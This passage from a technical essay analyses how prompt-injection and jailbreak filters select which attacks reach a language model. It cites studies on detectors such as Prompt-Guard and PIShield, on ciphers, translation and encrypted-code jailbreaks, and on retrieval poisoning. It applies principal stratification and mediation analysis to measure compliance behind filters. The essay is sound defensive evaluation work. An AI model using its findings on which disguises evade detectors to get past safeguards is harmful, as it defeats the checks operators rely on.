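The 86M detector missed 22% of the harmful-content attacks and 69% of the hijacks, so harmful content fell from 29% of all attacks to 11% of those that passed. In a separate experiment in the paper, the detector responded much more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction, which may explain the difference. It gave harmlessly worded instructions inside a document an average attack probability of 0.005.

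This shift had little effect on average compliance because the 3B model obeyed attacks in the two groups at similar rates, 42% for harmful content and 37% for hijacks. These figures come from a smaller test with 13 attacks in each of seven categories. Compliance varied far more between categories within the groups.

| Category | Passed by ProtectAI-v2 | Passed by Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Obeyed by the 3B model |
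|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji substitution | 73% | 53% | 100% |
| Scams and fraud | 50% | 33% | 62% |
| Base encoding | 57% | 73% | 38% |
| Language translation | 90% | 83% | 31% |
| Misinformation | 80% | 10% | 23% |
| Reverse text | 57% | 63% | 8% |
| Substitution ciphers | 70% | 73% | 8% |

If passing and compliance were independent within each category, these rates would imply that the 3B model obeys 36% of the attacks that the 86M detector passes and 42% of those it blocks. It actually obeyed 41% and 45%, so the mix of categories could explain all of this small difference.

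That difference is small because larger effects partly cancel. The detector blocks most scams, which the model often obeys, and passes most ciphers, which it rarely obeys. Both lower the conditional rate, but the detector also blocks 90% of the misinformation attacks, which the model seldom obeys, and this raises it. Without the misinformation category, the same calculation gives 36% for passing attacks and 49% for blocked ones. A benchmark with different proportions of the same attacks could therefore have shown clear selection by the same detector. With only 13 attacks per category, the compliance rates are too imprecise to estimate the size of that selection.

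### Opposite gaps in front of one model

The largest measured gaps come from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce harmful content. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) took 100 harmful requests and ran eight automated searches for prompts that would get a model to answer them. They ran one search against the undefended model and one against each of seven safeguards. They then ran all 800 resulting prompts through every safeguard and the undefended model.

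Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected model from 2023, complied with 73.5% of the prompts when undefended. A guard model, which is a language model trained to classify unsafe text, stopped all but 14 prompts, and Vicuna complied with about 11 of those (79%). With only 14 prompts, this rate can't be distinguished from 73.5%. The guard also checks the model's output, so it isn't purely an upstream filter. A probe that classifies prompts from the model's internal activations blocked 30 prompts, about 19 of which would have worked. It blocked so few that Vicuna's compliance rate on the remaining prompts was within half a percentage point of the undefended rate.

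Llama-2-7B-chat, also from 2023, refuses much more readily. In front of this model, a probe of the same kind blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, and a statistic that looks for unusual text blocked 295. Alotaibi and Ahmed summarize the effect with φ, the correlation across prompts between success with the filter and success without it. When a filter only blocks prompts and leaves the rest unchanged, every success with the filter is also a success without it, and the formula for φ simplifies to

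φ² = odds of success with the filter / odds of success without it,

where the odds are p / (1 − p) for a success rate p. Vicuna's results provide a check. The end-to-end rate with the probe was 71.1% and the undefended rate 73.5%, which gives a φ of 0.942, the value in the paper.

For Llama-2, φ was 0.965 with the probe. The probe therefore passed at least 93% (φ²) of the successful prompts but only 36% of all prompts, which made the conditional compliance rate at least 2.6 times the direct-delivery rate. With the unusual-text statistic, φ was only 0.520. The statistic passed 63% of all prompts but only about a third of the successful ones, so the conditional rate was between 0.4 and 0.6 times the direct-delivery rate. If Llama-2 complied with 20% of the prompts under direct delivery, the conditional rate would be about 53% with the probe and 10% with the statistic.

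These results support the earlier warning against judging a filter by its pass rate. The probe blocked 64% of the prompts but prevented hardly any harm, while the statistic blocked 37% and stopped most of the prompts that would have worked.

The probe's result may be due to the probe reading the activations of the model it protects. A prompt that moves the model away from refusing may also move those activations into the range the probe treats as harmless, while a prompt that fails to do so may trigger both the probe and a refusal. It is less clear why the unusual-text statistic caught so many working prompts. Both results come from a single run, without confidence intervals. Seven of the eight searches had also adapted their prompts to a safeguard, a complication discussed in a later section.

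### Differences between attack methods

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreak methods on seven models and ran several filters on the same prompts. For each method, it reports how often the model complied without a filter and how often each filter caught the prompt. These rates let us estimate the part of the gap that comes from differences between methods, but not the part that comes from differences within a method.

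Vicuna-7B complied with 69% of the prompts on average across nine attack methods. Weighting the methods by how often they pass LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, lowers the average to 53%. Weighting them by how often they pass InjecGuard, a prompt-injection detector, gives about 70%. The gap therefore depends on the filter, at about −15 points for LlamaGuard and almost zero for InjecGuard.

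Most of this difference comes from a single method, which hides the harmful request in encrypted text inside a programming task. Vicuna complied with only 12% of these prompts. LlamaGuard let 65% of them through, so they made up a third of the attacks that passed it. InjecGuard blocked all of these prompts. Without this method, the gap for LlamaGuard would be only about −2 points.

These estimates would be wrong if, within a method, the prompts that work are easier or harder to detect than those that fail. Xin and colleagues write that successful attacks on two Llama models tended to be stealthier and to pass the filters more often. If the same held among prompts from one method on one model, the gap would be less negative or even positive.

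### Detectors that read the model's internal state

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, studied newer and somewhat larger models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They ran 2,000 indirect injections on each model and compared five detectors that use the model's internal computations. They calculated each detector's AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

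| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield separates failed attacks from harmless text better than it separates successful ones, so a filter based on it would tend to pass the attacks that work. Attention Tracker does the reverse, so a filter based on it would tend to pass the attacks that fail. For each of the five detectors, the direction of the difference is the same on both models. However, this version of J-Lens couldn't serve as an upstream filter because it relies partly on the model's response.

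Gupta and Tembey suggest that the difference depends on what each detector measures. PIShield was trained to detect whether an injection is present, and an injection obvious enough to detect may also be easy for the model to reject. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has shifted away from the user's instruction, which is closer to measuring whether the model obeys the attack.

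This explanation is plausible but doesn't hold for every detector that checks whether an injection is present. Gupta and Tembey also cite BASIS, another 2026 study, whose presence detector tended to score successful attacks higher than failed ones. That score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707. Unlike PIShield, a filter based on it would tend to block a larger share of successful attacks than of failed ones.

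AUROC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed filter uses only one. The size of the gap, and possibly its sign, would depend on which threshold the operator chose. Gupta and Tembey had replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with rewritten versions that succeeded, so the collection of attacks was unusual. The table is therefore good evidence that filters can select in either direction on 2026 models, but it doesn't give the size of any gap.

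### Changes of mix with an unknown effect

Other studies show that a filter changes which attacks get through, but they don't show how this affects compliance. The previous section gave two examples from *SearchInject*: near-copies and title stuffing. The table adds the other two kinds of hostile page, again behind the keyword-based retriever.

| Kind of page | Exposed without the defence | Exposed with it | Share without | Share with |
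|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query terms stuffed into the title | 300 | 25 | 27% | 13% |
| Query terms in hidden metadata | 300 | 37 | 27% | 19% |
| Opens with a summary written for the query | 300 | 69 | 27% | 36% |
| Near-copy of a genuine document | 229 | 59 | 20% | 31% |

Pages of the last two kinds resemble useful search results, and their combined share rises from 47% to 67%. If a model obeyed these pages 10 percentage points more often than the other two kinds, this shift would raise the conditional rate by about 2 points. A 50-point difference would raise it by about 10 points.

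Whether a hostile page gets past the defence also depends on its instruction, which probably affects compliance more than the rest of the page does. With a retriever that combines two ranking methods, 15% of all hostile pages got past the defence, compared with 50% of those whose instruction was a question about sentiment and 48% of those whose instruction was a conversational request. These instructions resemble ordinary text, so the detector misses them more often. A model might also be more likely to follow them, but it might equally treat them as part of the document and carry on with its task.

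The study's follow-up couldn't settle this because the researchers confirmed no case of compliance, even without the defence. The setup may have contributed, since the two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, had to give a fixed verdict on a scientific claim with a short explanation. The researchers had also chosen the follow-up's 104 attacks because they reached the top five results, so even with more obedient models the test would have measured the defence's selection, not the retriever's.

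*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) found even narrower selection by detectors that screen legal contracts. The detector PIGuard flagged 60.7% of one kind of hostile instruction, which the paper calls suppression, and between 0% and 21.4% of each of the other four kinds. An older ProtectAI detector flagged 29 of 280 attacks, 28 of them suppression. Tests with newly worded attacks suggested that the detectors were responding to particular phrases rather than to the purpose of the instruction. Sorting attacks by purpose would therefore miss much of this selection.

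### Small and old target models

The studies that recorded actual filter decisions used target models much less capable than those of late 2026. Vicuna and Llama-2 date from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and the versions tested have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Xin and colleagues also tested the commercial models GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are stronger but also old.

Their results suggest that the gap behind a given filter can change sign with a more capable model. GPT-4o complied with 71% of the encrypted-text attacks and Vicuna with 12%, perhaps because GPT-4o was better at decoding them. LlamaGuard passed most of these attacks for both models. Over six methods tested on both models, leaving out one whose GPT-4o results appear to be misprinted, the estimated gap behind LlamaGuard is about −15 points for Vicuna and +5 for GPT-4o. Several methods generate new prompts for each model, so the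 attacks weren't identical. Even so, a filter that mostly passes attacks too difficult for a weak model to follow may pass the most effective attacks on a stronger one.

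## What does principal stratification estimate, and can the strata be observed?

Principal stratification is a statistical method for comparing two conditions when the outcome appears only in some cases and the condition affects which ones. It groups the cases by whether the outcome would appear under each condition and compares outcomes within a group. For a filtered pipeline, it estimates how a change affects compliance among the attacks that reach the model both before and after the change. Statisticians developed the method for medical and social experiments, where they usually can't tell which group a person belongs to, but someone testing a filter can often tell which group an attack belongs to.

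### Four groups of attacks

Researchers running a trial often adjust for something that happened after treatment began, such as whether a patient kept taking the drug. Frangakis and Rubin (2002) pointed out in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* that the standard adjustments don't estimate causal effects. If one drug is harsher than the other, the patients who manage to stay on it may be unusually healthy. Comparing them with the patients who stayed on the milder drug would mix the drugs' effects with differences in the patients' health.

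Principal stratification classifies each patient by the two values the later variable would take, one under each treatment. Each possible pair of values defines a principal stratum. The treatment a patient gets doesn't change the pair, so researchers can use the stratum like age or any other characteristic fixed before the trial. A difference in outcomes between treatments within a stratum is therefore a causal effect.

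For attacks, the later variable is S. Let S(old) be 1 if an attack would pass under the old condition, and S(new) be 1 if it would pass under the new one. (Statisticians usually write S(0) and S(1).) The table sorts the 1,000 attacks from the earlier example, with filter 1 as the old condition and filter 2 as the new one. It assumes monotonicity, meaning here that filter 2 lets through nothing that filter 1 blocks. It also assumes that model A obeys 60% of plain attacks and 10% of disguised ones in every stratum.

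| Principal stratum | S(old) | S(new) | Plain | Disguised | Total | A would obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-passing | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 35 (35%) |
| Old-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 350 | 350 | 35 (10%) |
| New-only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Never-passing | 0 | 0 | 450 | 100 | 550 | 280 (51%) |

Only the always-passing attacks get a response from the model under both conditions. Let Y(old) and Y(new) stand for whether the model complies in the running system under each condition. The effect among always-passing attacks is then

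P(Y(new) = 1 given S(old) = S(new) = 1) − P(Y(old) = 1 given S(old) = S(new) = 1).

Model A obeys 35 of these 100 attacks behind either filter, so the effect is zero. The conditional rates still differ by 19.4 points (15.6% behind filter 1 and 35% behind filter 2), but only because filter 1 also lets through the 350 old-only attacks, which A rarely obeys.

The effect can be nonzero even when the model stays the same. A new filter may remove documents that surrounded the attack or move the attack up the list, and shopping-assistant tests by Yin and colleagues suggest that position can matter.

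The method is more useful when several things change at once, such as when an update replaces both model A with model B and filter 1 with filter 2. As before, B obeys 20% of plain attacks and 30% of disguised ones. The conditional rate rises from 15.6% to 25%, which makes B look more compliant than A. But of the 100 always-passing attacks, A obeys 35 and B obeys 25, so the effect on these attacks is a 10-percentage-point fall in compliance.

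The strata also account for the change in the end-to-end rate. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes*, note that the overall effect in a trial is the average of the stratum effects, weighted by the size of each stratum. Since a blocked attack counts as a failure, the corresponding formula for attacks is

change in end-to-end rate = always-passing share × effect among always-passing attacks + new-only share × compliance under the new condition − old-only share × compliance under the old condition.

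For the update, this gives 0.10 × (−10) + 0 − 0.35 × 10, or −4.5 points, which matches the fall from 7% to 2.5%. The always-passing attacks contribute 1 point of the reduction, and the attacks that no longer pass contribute the other 3.5.

### Outcomes that exist only for survivors

Frangakis and Rubin introduced the term "principal strata", but parts of the idea are older. Judea Pearl's critical review *Principal Stratification – a Goal or a Tool?* (2011) cites 1986 work by James Robins on the effect of a treatment among people who would survive with or without it.

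Studies of quality of life show why that effect is worth estimating. *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials* (Li, Allore and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses an English trial that gave some older people safety sensors for their homes and others the usual care. The outcome was quality of life after 12 months, but 127 of the 1,189 participants had died or become too ill to answer. If the sensors kept some frail people alive, those people would lower the sensor group's average score, even if the sensors made nobody's life worse. The reanalysis therefore estimates the survivor average causal effect, which is the effect among "always-survivors", the people who would survive in either group.

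Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes are Truncated by "Death"*, argued that outcomes truncated by death aren't ordinary missing data, because there is no score left to record. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Broken Randomized Experiments by Principal Stratification*, contrast this with a patient who leaves the study by moving to another city, and who still has a quality of life that nobody records. They treat the wages of people without jobs as undefined, like the quality of life of the dead.

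A blocked attack falls between these cases. In the running system the model never reads the attack, so there is no response to record. But a tester can obtain a response by delivering the attack directly to the model, while nothing similar is possible for a patient who has died. An evaluator can therefore compare two models on every attack, not only on the always-passing ones. The always-passing effect still has the advantage of describing attacks in the positions and among the neighbouring documents that the real filters give them. With direct delivery, the tester must choose a position and neighbours for each blocked attack.

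### The parallel with vaccine trials

A vaccine that fails to prevent an infection may still make the illness milder. Researchers testing HIV vaccines look for this by measuring viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, in people who become infected. Gilbert, Bosch and Hudgens (2003), in *Sensitivity analysis for the assessment of causal vaccine effects on viral load*, explain why comparing infected vaccine recipients with infected placebo recipients doesn't measure a causal effect. Trials assign people to the two groups at random, but infection later selects a subset of each.

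*On Modeling HIV and T Cells In Vivo* (Wick, Gilbert and Self, 2006) describes how this selection could make a harmless vaccine look harmful. Suppose the vaccine prevents infection only in people with strong immune systems and has no effect on viral load. Vaccinated people who still become infected will then have weaker immune systems, on average, than infected people in the placebo group, so their viral loads will be higher and the vaccine will appear to have raised them. Switching from filter 1 to filter 2 makes model A look worse for the same reason.

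| Vaccine trial | Filter evaluation |
|---|---|
| Participant | Attack |
| Placebo or vaccine | Old or new filter |
| Infection | Passing the filter |
| Viral load after infection | Compliance after passing |
| People who would be infected either way | Always-passing attacks |

Gilbert and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect among people who would become infected whether they received the vaccine or the placebo. Wick and colleagues explain that identifying these people would require each participant's result under both assignments, and a trial reveals only one. *Vaccine Effects on In-hospital COVID-19 Outcomes* describes the same mixture of groups among COVID-19 patients. Both the vaccinated and the unvaccinated patients in hospital include people who would have been there regardless of vaccination. The remaining vaccinated patients are people whom the vaccine harmed, and the remaining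 unvaccinated patients are people whom it would have kept out of hospital.

Under monotonicity, the assumption that the vaccine never causes an infection, every infected vaccine recipient would also have become infected if given the placebo, so these recipients all belong to one stratum. The infected placebo recipients are still a mix of strata, because the vaccine would have protected some of them. Gilbert and colleagues modeled how an infected placebo recipient's viral load relates to the chance that the same person would have become infected if given the vaccine. The data can't determine the strength of that relationship, so they chose a range of plausible values and reported the effect for each.

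The range can be wide. A panel of ten experts considered how a tenfold higher viral load might change the odds of infection under vaccination in STEP, an HIV vaccine trial. Their proposed range ran from halving those odds to multiplying them by seven.

### Running one attack under both conditions

A tester can copy an attack, which removes the main obstacle that trial researchers face. If both filters are fixed and deterministic, the tester can run all 1,000 attacks through each filter in the same setting and read each attack's stratum from the two decisions. Comparing the model's responses to the always-passing attacks then gives the effect. This application to attack filters is derived from the standard results for trials but needs fewer assumptions.

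Copying attacks also lets the tester check monotonicity instead of assuming it, by counting the new-only attacks. Some changes cannot produce any, such as lowering the score at which an existing classifier blocks a document or adding a classifier after the other stages, because they can only block more attacks. Replacing one classifier with another can produce new-only attacks, and so can removing suspicious documents before the retriever fills its list. For example, if a defence deletes three of the top ten results, the next three move up, and an attack that ranked twelfth enters the list.

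Without copies, the tester would be in the position of a trial researcher. Suppose the tester sent a random half of the attacks to each filter. About 45% would pass filter 1 and 10% would pass filter 2. With monotonicity, the tester could use these rates to work out the size of each stratum. The tester could also measure how often A obeys always-passing attacks under filter 2, because only those attacks pass it. But the attacks that pass filter 1 would be a mixture of always-passing and old-only attacks, so the tester would need further assumptions to separate them or would have to settle for bounds, which a later section covers.

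In *Confidently Wrong*, the study of 210 injections discussed earlier, every detector scored every document, so the strata can be observed. ProtectAI-v2 passed 143 documents and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 passed 117. At least 50 documents must have passed both, since 143 + 117 exceeds 210 by 50, and at most 117 could have. Applying the same calculation to each of the seven attack categories narrows the range to between 58 and 109. Matching the two detectors' decisions document by document would give the exact number.

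The 7B model obeyed 38% of the documents that ProtectAI-v2 passed and 44% of those that Prompt-Guard-2 passed. Both figures come from the same set of responses, so the always-passing effect is zero by construction. The 6-point difference comes only from which documents each detector passed.

The tester has to define "passing" before sorting the attacks. For instance, a retriever may fetch only part of a hostile document, and the tester must decide whether that counts. Researchers make a similar choice in cancer trials when they turn the time a patient stayed on treatment into a yes-or-no variable. Zhou and colleagues warn that the cut-off can change who belongs to each stratum, and they recommend repeating the analysis with different cut-offs.

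### Filters with a random element

Many pipelines vary between runs because, for example, a language model may rerank documents differently or an agent may write a new search query. Suppose one attack passes the old filter on 80% of runs and the new filter on 50%. A tester can measure both percentages as precisely as they like by repeating the runs, but still won't know how often the attack would pass both filters.

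The old filter blocks the attack 20% of the time. At most 20 of the new filter's 50 percentage points can therefore fall on occasions when the old filter would have blocked it, so the attack passes both at least 30% of the time. It can't pass both more often than it passes the new filter, which sets the upper limit at 50%. In general, with p for each filter's pass probability,

max(0, p(old) + p(new) − 1) ≤ P(pass both) ≤ min(p(old), p(new)).

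Where the answer falls within this range depends on the coupling, the rule that matches random draws in one condition to those in the other. With independent draws, the attack passes both filters 40% of the time. Suppose instead that each filter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and passes the attack if the number is below its pass probability. If both filters use the same number, the attack passes both 50% of the time. If the new filter uses 1 minus the old filter's number, the attack passes both 30% of the time.

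This choice can greatly change the estimated effect. Suppose an operator replaces the old filter with a new one and model A with model B in the same update, and equal numbers of plain and disguised attacks arrive. Each plain attack has an 80% chance of passing the old filter and a 50% chance of passing the new one, while each disguised attack has a 50% chance of passing each filter.

| Coupling | Plain attacks passing both | Disguised attacks passing both | A's compliance | B's compliance | Effect |
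|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same draw | 50% | 50% | 35% | 25% | −10 points |
| Independent draws | 40% | 25% | 41% | 24% | −17 points |
| Opposite draws | 30% | 0% | 60% | 20% | −40 points |

The pass probabilities and the two models' behaviour are the same in all three rows. Separate runs of the two filters would therefore produce the same data in each case, and even unlimited repetition wouldn't identify the effect. Assuming monotonicity means choosing the top row, because monotonicity requires every attack that passes the new filter to pass the old one too. No experiment could check that assumption here, because it concerns an imagined pairing of separate runs.

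Sometimes the two conditions share a random step. If an agent's search is random but the classifiers behind it are deterministic, the tester can save the search results and run both classifiers on them. This reveals each attack's stratum in that search, although the same attack may belong to another stratum in the next one.

Where no step is shared, a tester can group attacks by their measured pass probabilities instead. An attack that passes each filter at least 95% of the time must pass both at least 90% of the time, however the two outcomes depend on each other, so comparing responses to such attacks approximates the always-passing effect. The result excludes attacks with middling pass probabilities, which may be most of them. Randomness in the model's answers is less of a problem because the strata depend only on the filter, so the tester can average several responses to each attack.

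### Matched outcomes under a defence

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, used a matched design, which can reveal things that two separate rates can't. They studied knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants passages that state a false answer to a question. For each question they saved four answers, covering clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without a defence. They kept the question, the attacker's answer, the model and the way it generated text the same throughout.

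One of the defences was an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the retrieved text and its own knowledge. Dahal and Xiong tested it with Llama-3-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, planting an average of one passage per question. They counted a response as positive if it contained the attacker's answer.

| Answers under poisoned retrieval | Positive with the defence | Negative with the defence | Total |
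|---|---|---|---|
| Positive without the defence | 40 | 20 (prevented) | 60 |
| Negative without the defence | 20 (introduced) | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The total is 60 positive answers with or without the defence, because the defence prevented 20 and introduced 20. Comparing only the totals would miss these 40 changes, while counting only the prevented attacks would overstate the benefit as a third of the 60 successes stopped. With five planted passages per question, the defence prevented 65 positive answers and introduced one, reducing the total from 96 to 32.

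These groups resemble principal strata, but they describe how the outcome changes, not whether an attack passes a filter. A prevented answer may mean that TrustRAG removed the planted passage, or that the model read it and rejected it. An answer can also be positive without a planted passage, as happened for 17 of the 100 questions with clean retrieval and no defence. To obtain pass strata, a tester would have to record whether each planted passage remained after filtering.

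Many of the transitions were also scoring errors. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that had changed and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. When a language-model judge rescored all the answers for endorsement instead of mention, it found 35 positives without the defence and 11 with it. The defence now looked useful, although the judge's verdict was uncertain for 9 answers without it and 10 with it. Matching the questions therefore didn't prevent the bias from a scoring rule that made more mistakes on defended answers.

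The study's questions shared planted passages in groups of ten, so the results within a group weren't independent, and the confidence intervals allow for this. Dependence would also affect pass strata, because planted documents in a shared collection can compete for the same few places in the search results. Whether one attack passes may then depend on which others are present, so a tester should keep the rest of the collection the same under both conditions.

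### Objections to the always-passing effect

Pearl accepts sorting cases into strata, using a stratum to approximate an answer about the whole population, and studying a stratum for its own sake, as in research on people who would survive under either treatment. He objects to researchers who estimate a stratum effect because the method supplies one, without explaining why anyone needs it. He wrote that "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions", and that only one of the principal stratification papers he had read properly justified its choice.

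Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in their *Commentary on "Principal stratification – a goal or a tool?"*, replied that some stratum effects in vaccine trials are of scientific interest. The same defence applies to some filter evaluations. An operator who has just updated a system may reasonably want to know whether the model is now better at handling the attacks that still get through, and the always-passing effect measures this. But that effect is a poor basis for choosing a model to use behind many different filters, because the set of always-passing attacks depends on the pair of filters.

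In the example, model A's compliance rate on the always-passing attacks depends heavily on which filters the tester compares. When the tester compares filter 1 with filter 2, there are 100 always-passing attacks, and A obeys 35% of them. When the tester compares filter 1 with no filter, the always-passing attacks are the 450 that pass filter 1, and A obeys 15.6% of them. A tester also can't add the effects of two successive updates to get their combined effect, because the two effects may describe different attacks. A comparison across three versions requires the attacks that pass in all three.

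Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, argue that the strata are meaningful only in rare cases of strong functional dependence, and perhaps not useful even then. A fixed deterministic filter is arguably one of those cases, since the attack and its setting determine whether the attack passes. The objection is much harder to answer for random filters, where the stratum depends on a coupling that the tester has to invent.

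*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that a principal stratum is an unknown part of the population that may be small or empty, which makes its role in decisions unclear. With a deterministic filter, the tester knows exactly which attacks belong to the stratum, but there may be very few. If two filters each pass 10% of attacks independently, about 10 in 1,000 will pass both. A compliance rate based on 10 attacks can easily be wrong by 30 percentage points.

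Despite these criticisms, the method is established in medicine. Zhou and colleagues note that an international guideline for clinical trials lists it among five strategies for dealing with events that occur after treatment starts. They call it the most challenging of the five and report that some critics recommend mediation analysis, which divides an effect by the routes through which it occurs.

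Pearl's sharpest criticism is of using principal strata for that purpose. Restricting the analysis to cases whose intermediate variable doesn't change leaves out every case that a treatment affects both directly and through that variable. In the update from model A and filter 1 to model B and filter 2, the always-passing effect is a 10-point drop in compliance. Yet if the operator had changed only the model and kept filter 1, the end-to-end success rate would have risen from 7% to 13%. Of the 350 old-only attacks, A obeys 35 and B would have obeyed 105, and those 70 extra successes outweigh the 10 fewer among the always-passing attacks.

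Pearl says that Frangakis and Rubin avoided quantities that require setting the intermediate variable because researchers didn't directly control that variable in the studies they considered. That reason doesn't apply to a tester, who can deliver the 350 attacks to B and count how many it obeys.

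## What can mediation analysis separate that a conditional rate cannot?

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a change into the part that works through an intermediate step, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Frauen and colleagues describe the documents that a retrieval-augmented system fetches as a mediator, since the search affects the answer through them. When an attacker rewords an attack, the mediator is whether the attack passes the filter. The new wording can change that, and it can also change how the model responds. A conditional compliance rate leaves out the blocked attacks, so it can't show how many more or fewer attacks the rewording got past the filter.

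### One goal in two wordings

Suppose a tester has 1,000 attack goals and writes each one in a plain version and a disguised version. As with filter 1 and model A in the earlier example, the filter passes 10% of plain versions and 80% of disguised ones, and the model complies with 60% of plain versions and 10% of disguised ones when they are delivered directly. Assume for now that passing and compliance are independent across goals, so that knowing which versions of a goal pass doesn't help predict which versions the model would obey.

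The disguise raises the end-to-end success rate from 6% to 8% and lowers the conditional compliance rate from 60% to 10%. Neither comparison shows that the 2-point rise is the net result of two much larger effects that almost cancel. To separate these effects, the tester has to consider what would happen if the filter screened one version of a goal and the model read the other.

| | Model reads the plain version | Model reads the disguised version |
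|---|---|---|
| Filter screens the plain version | 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% |
| Filter screens the disguised version | 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% | 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% |

An ordinary attack gives the filter and the model the same version, so its success rate is either 6% or 8%. For the plain attack, changing only the version the filter screens raises the success rate from 6% to 48%, a gain of 42 percentage points. Then changing the version the model reads lowers it to 8%, a loss of 40 points.

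### Controlled and natural effects

Version 0 of each goal is plain and version 1 is disguised. S(0) and S(1) show whether each version would pass the filter. Y(a, s) shows whether the attack succeeds when the model's copy is version a and delivery is set to s. Y(0,0) and Y(1,0) are always 0 because an attack that never arrives can't succeed. Y(0,1) and Y(1,1) show whether each version succeeds when delivered directly to the model.

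A controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the version while holding the mediator at one value for every goal. With every attack delivered, it is

E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = 10% − 60% = −50 points,

which is the difference between the two direct-delivery compliance rates. With every attack blocked, it is zero. There is no controlled indirect effect to go with it. As Pearl explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), holding variables constant can't switch off the direct route. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the 2-point total gives 52 points, but no change to what the filter screens produces a gain of that size in this example.

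Natural effects instead let the mediator take the value it would have had anyway in each case. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The controlled direct effect compares results with and without the drug when every patient takes the same dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect makes the same comparison when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing each patient's aspirin from that amount to the amount they would have taken with the drug, while giving no one the drug.

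Since success requires delivery, Y(a, S(b)) equals S(b) × Y(a,1), where a is the version that the model reads and b the version that the filter screens. For the change from plain to disguised, this gives

natural direct effect = E[S(0)(Y(1,1) − Y(0,1))] = 1% − 6% = −5 points

natural indirect effect = E[(S(1) − S(0))Y(0,1)] = 48% − 6% = +42 points.

The natural direct effect is a tenth of the controlled direct effect because the filter blocks 90% of the plain versions. For those goals, the wording the model would have read has no effect on the outcome.

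### Why the split depends on the order

The two natural effects add up to 37 points, but the total effect is only 2. The difference of −35 points is an interaction. The disguise raises the pass rate by 70 points and lowers compliance by 50, and 0.70 × (−0.50) is −0.35. More attacks reach the model because of the disguise, but the model does not comply with most of these extra attacks.

To get parts that add up, the tester has to make the two changes one after the other. Changing passage first gives

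total effect = E[(S(1) − S(0))Y(0,1)] + E[S(1)(Y(1,1) − Y(0,1))] = 42 − 40 = 2 points.

Changing what the model reads first gives

total effect = E[S(0)(Y(1,1) − Y(0,1))] + E[(S(1) − S(0))Y(1,1)] = −5 + 7 = 2 points.

Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced both divisions in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. They called an effect "pure" if it leaves out the interaction and "total" if it includes it, so the 42 points are a pure indirect effect and the 7 points are a total indirect effect.

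Neither order is more correct than the other, because getting past the filter adds more to an attack's success when the model is more likely to comply. A claim that "passage contributed 42 points" should therefore include the order, and reporting all four cells is safer. Ratios avoid the problem in this example because the disguise multiplies the pass rate by 8 and divides compliance by 6 in either order. This works only if passing and compliance are independent across goals.

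### Quantities that combine two versions

The 48% cell is a cross-world quantity because it combines S(1), from a world where the attack is disguised, with Y(0,1), from a world where the attack is plain.

Medical researchers usually can't observe such a quantity. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) explain in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* that researchers would have to give a patient one treatment and record the mediator, then give the same patient the other treatment while holding the mediator at its recorded value. A patient who has had the first treatment is usually no longer a fair test of the second. Robins and Greenland had already shown that when the treatment and the mediator interact, even a trial that randomizes both can't separate direct from indirect effects. A filter always creates such an interaction, because the wording can affect the model only if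 the attack gets through.

A tester can avoid this problem because the filter and the model are separate components and an attack can be copied. For each goal, the tester runs both versions through the filter to record S(0) and S(1), then sends both directly to the model to record Y(0,1) and Y(1,1). Averaging S(1) × Y(0,1) over the goals gives the value for the mixed cell, which combines the filter's result on the disguised version with the model's result on the plain one.

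The tester has to match the records by goal. Suppose the model would obey the plain version for 440 of the 800 goals whose disguised version passes, and for 160 of the other 200. This might happen if short, definite requests were easy to obey and hard to disguise. The overall rates are still 80% and 60%, but the mixed cell falls from 48% to 44%, and the split becomes +38 and −36. From the two rates alone, the tester could tell only that the cell lies between 40% and 60%, by the same reasoning that earlier bounded the share of runs in which an attack passes both filters.

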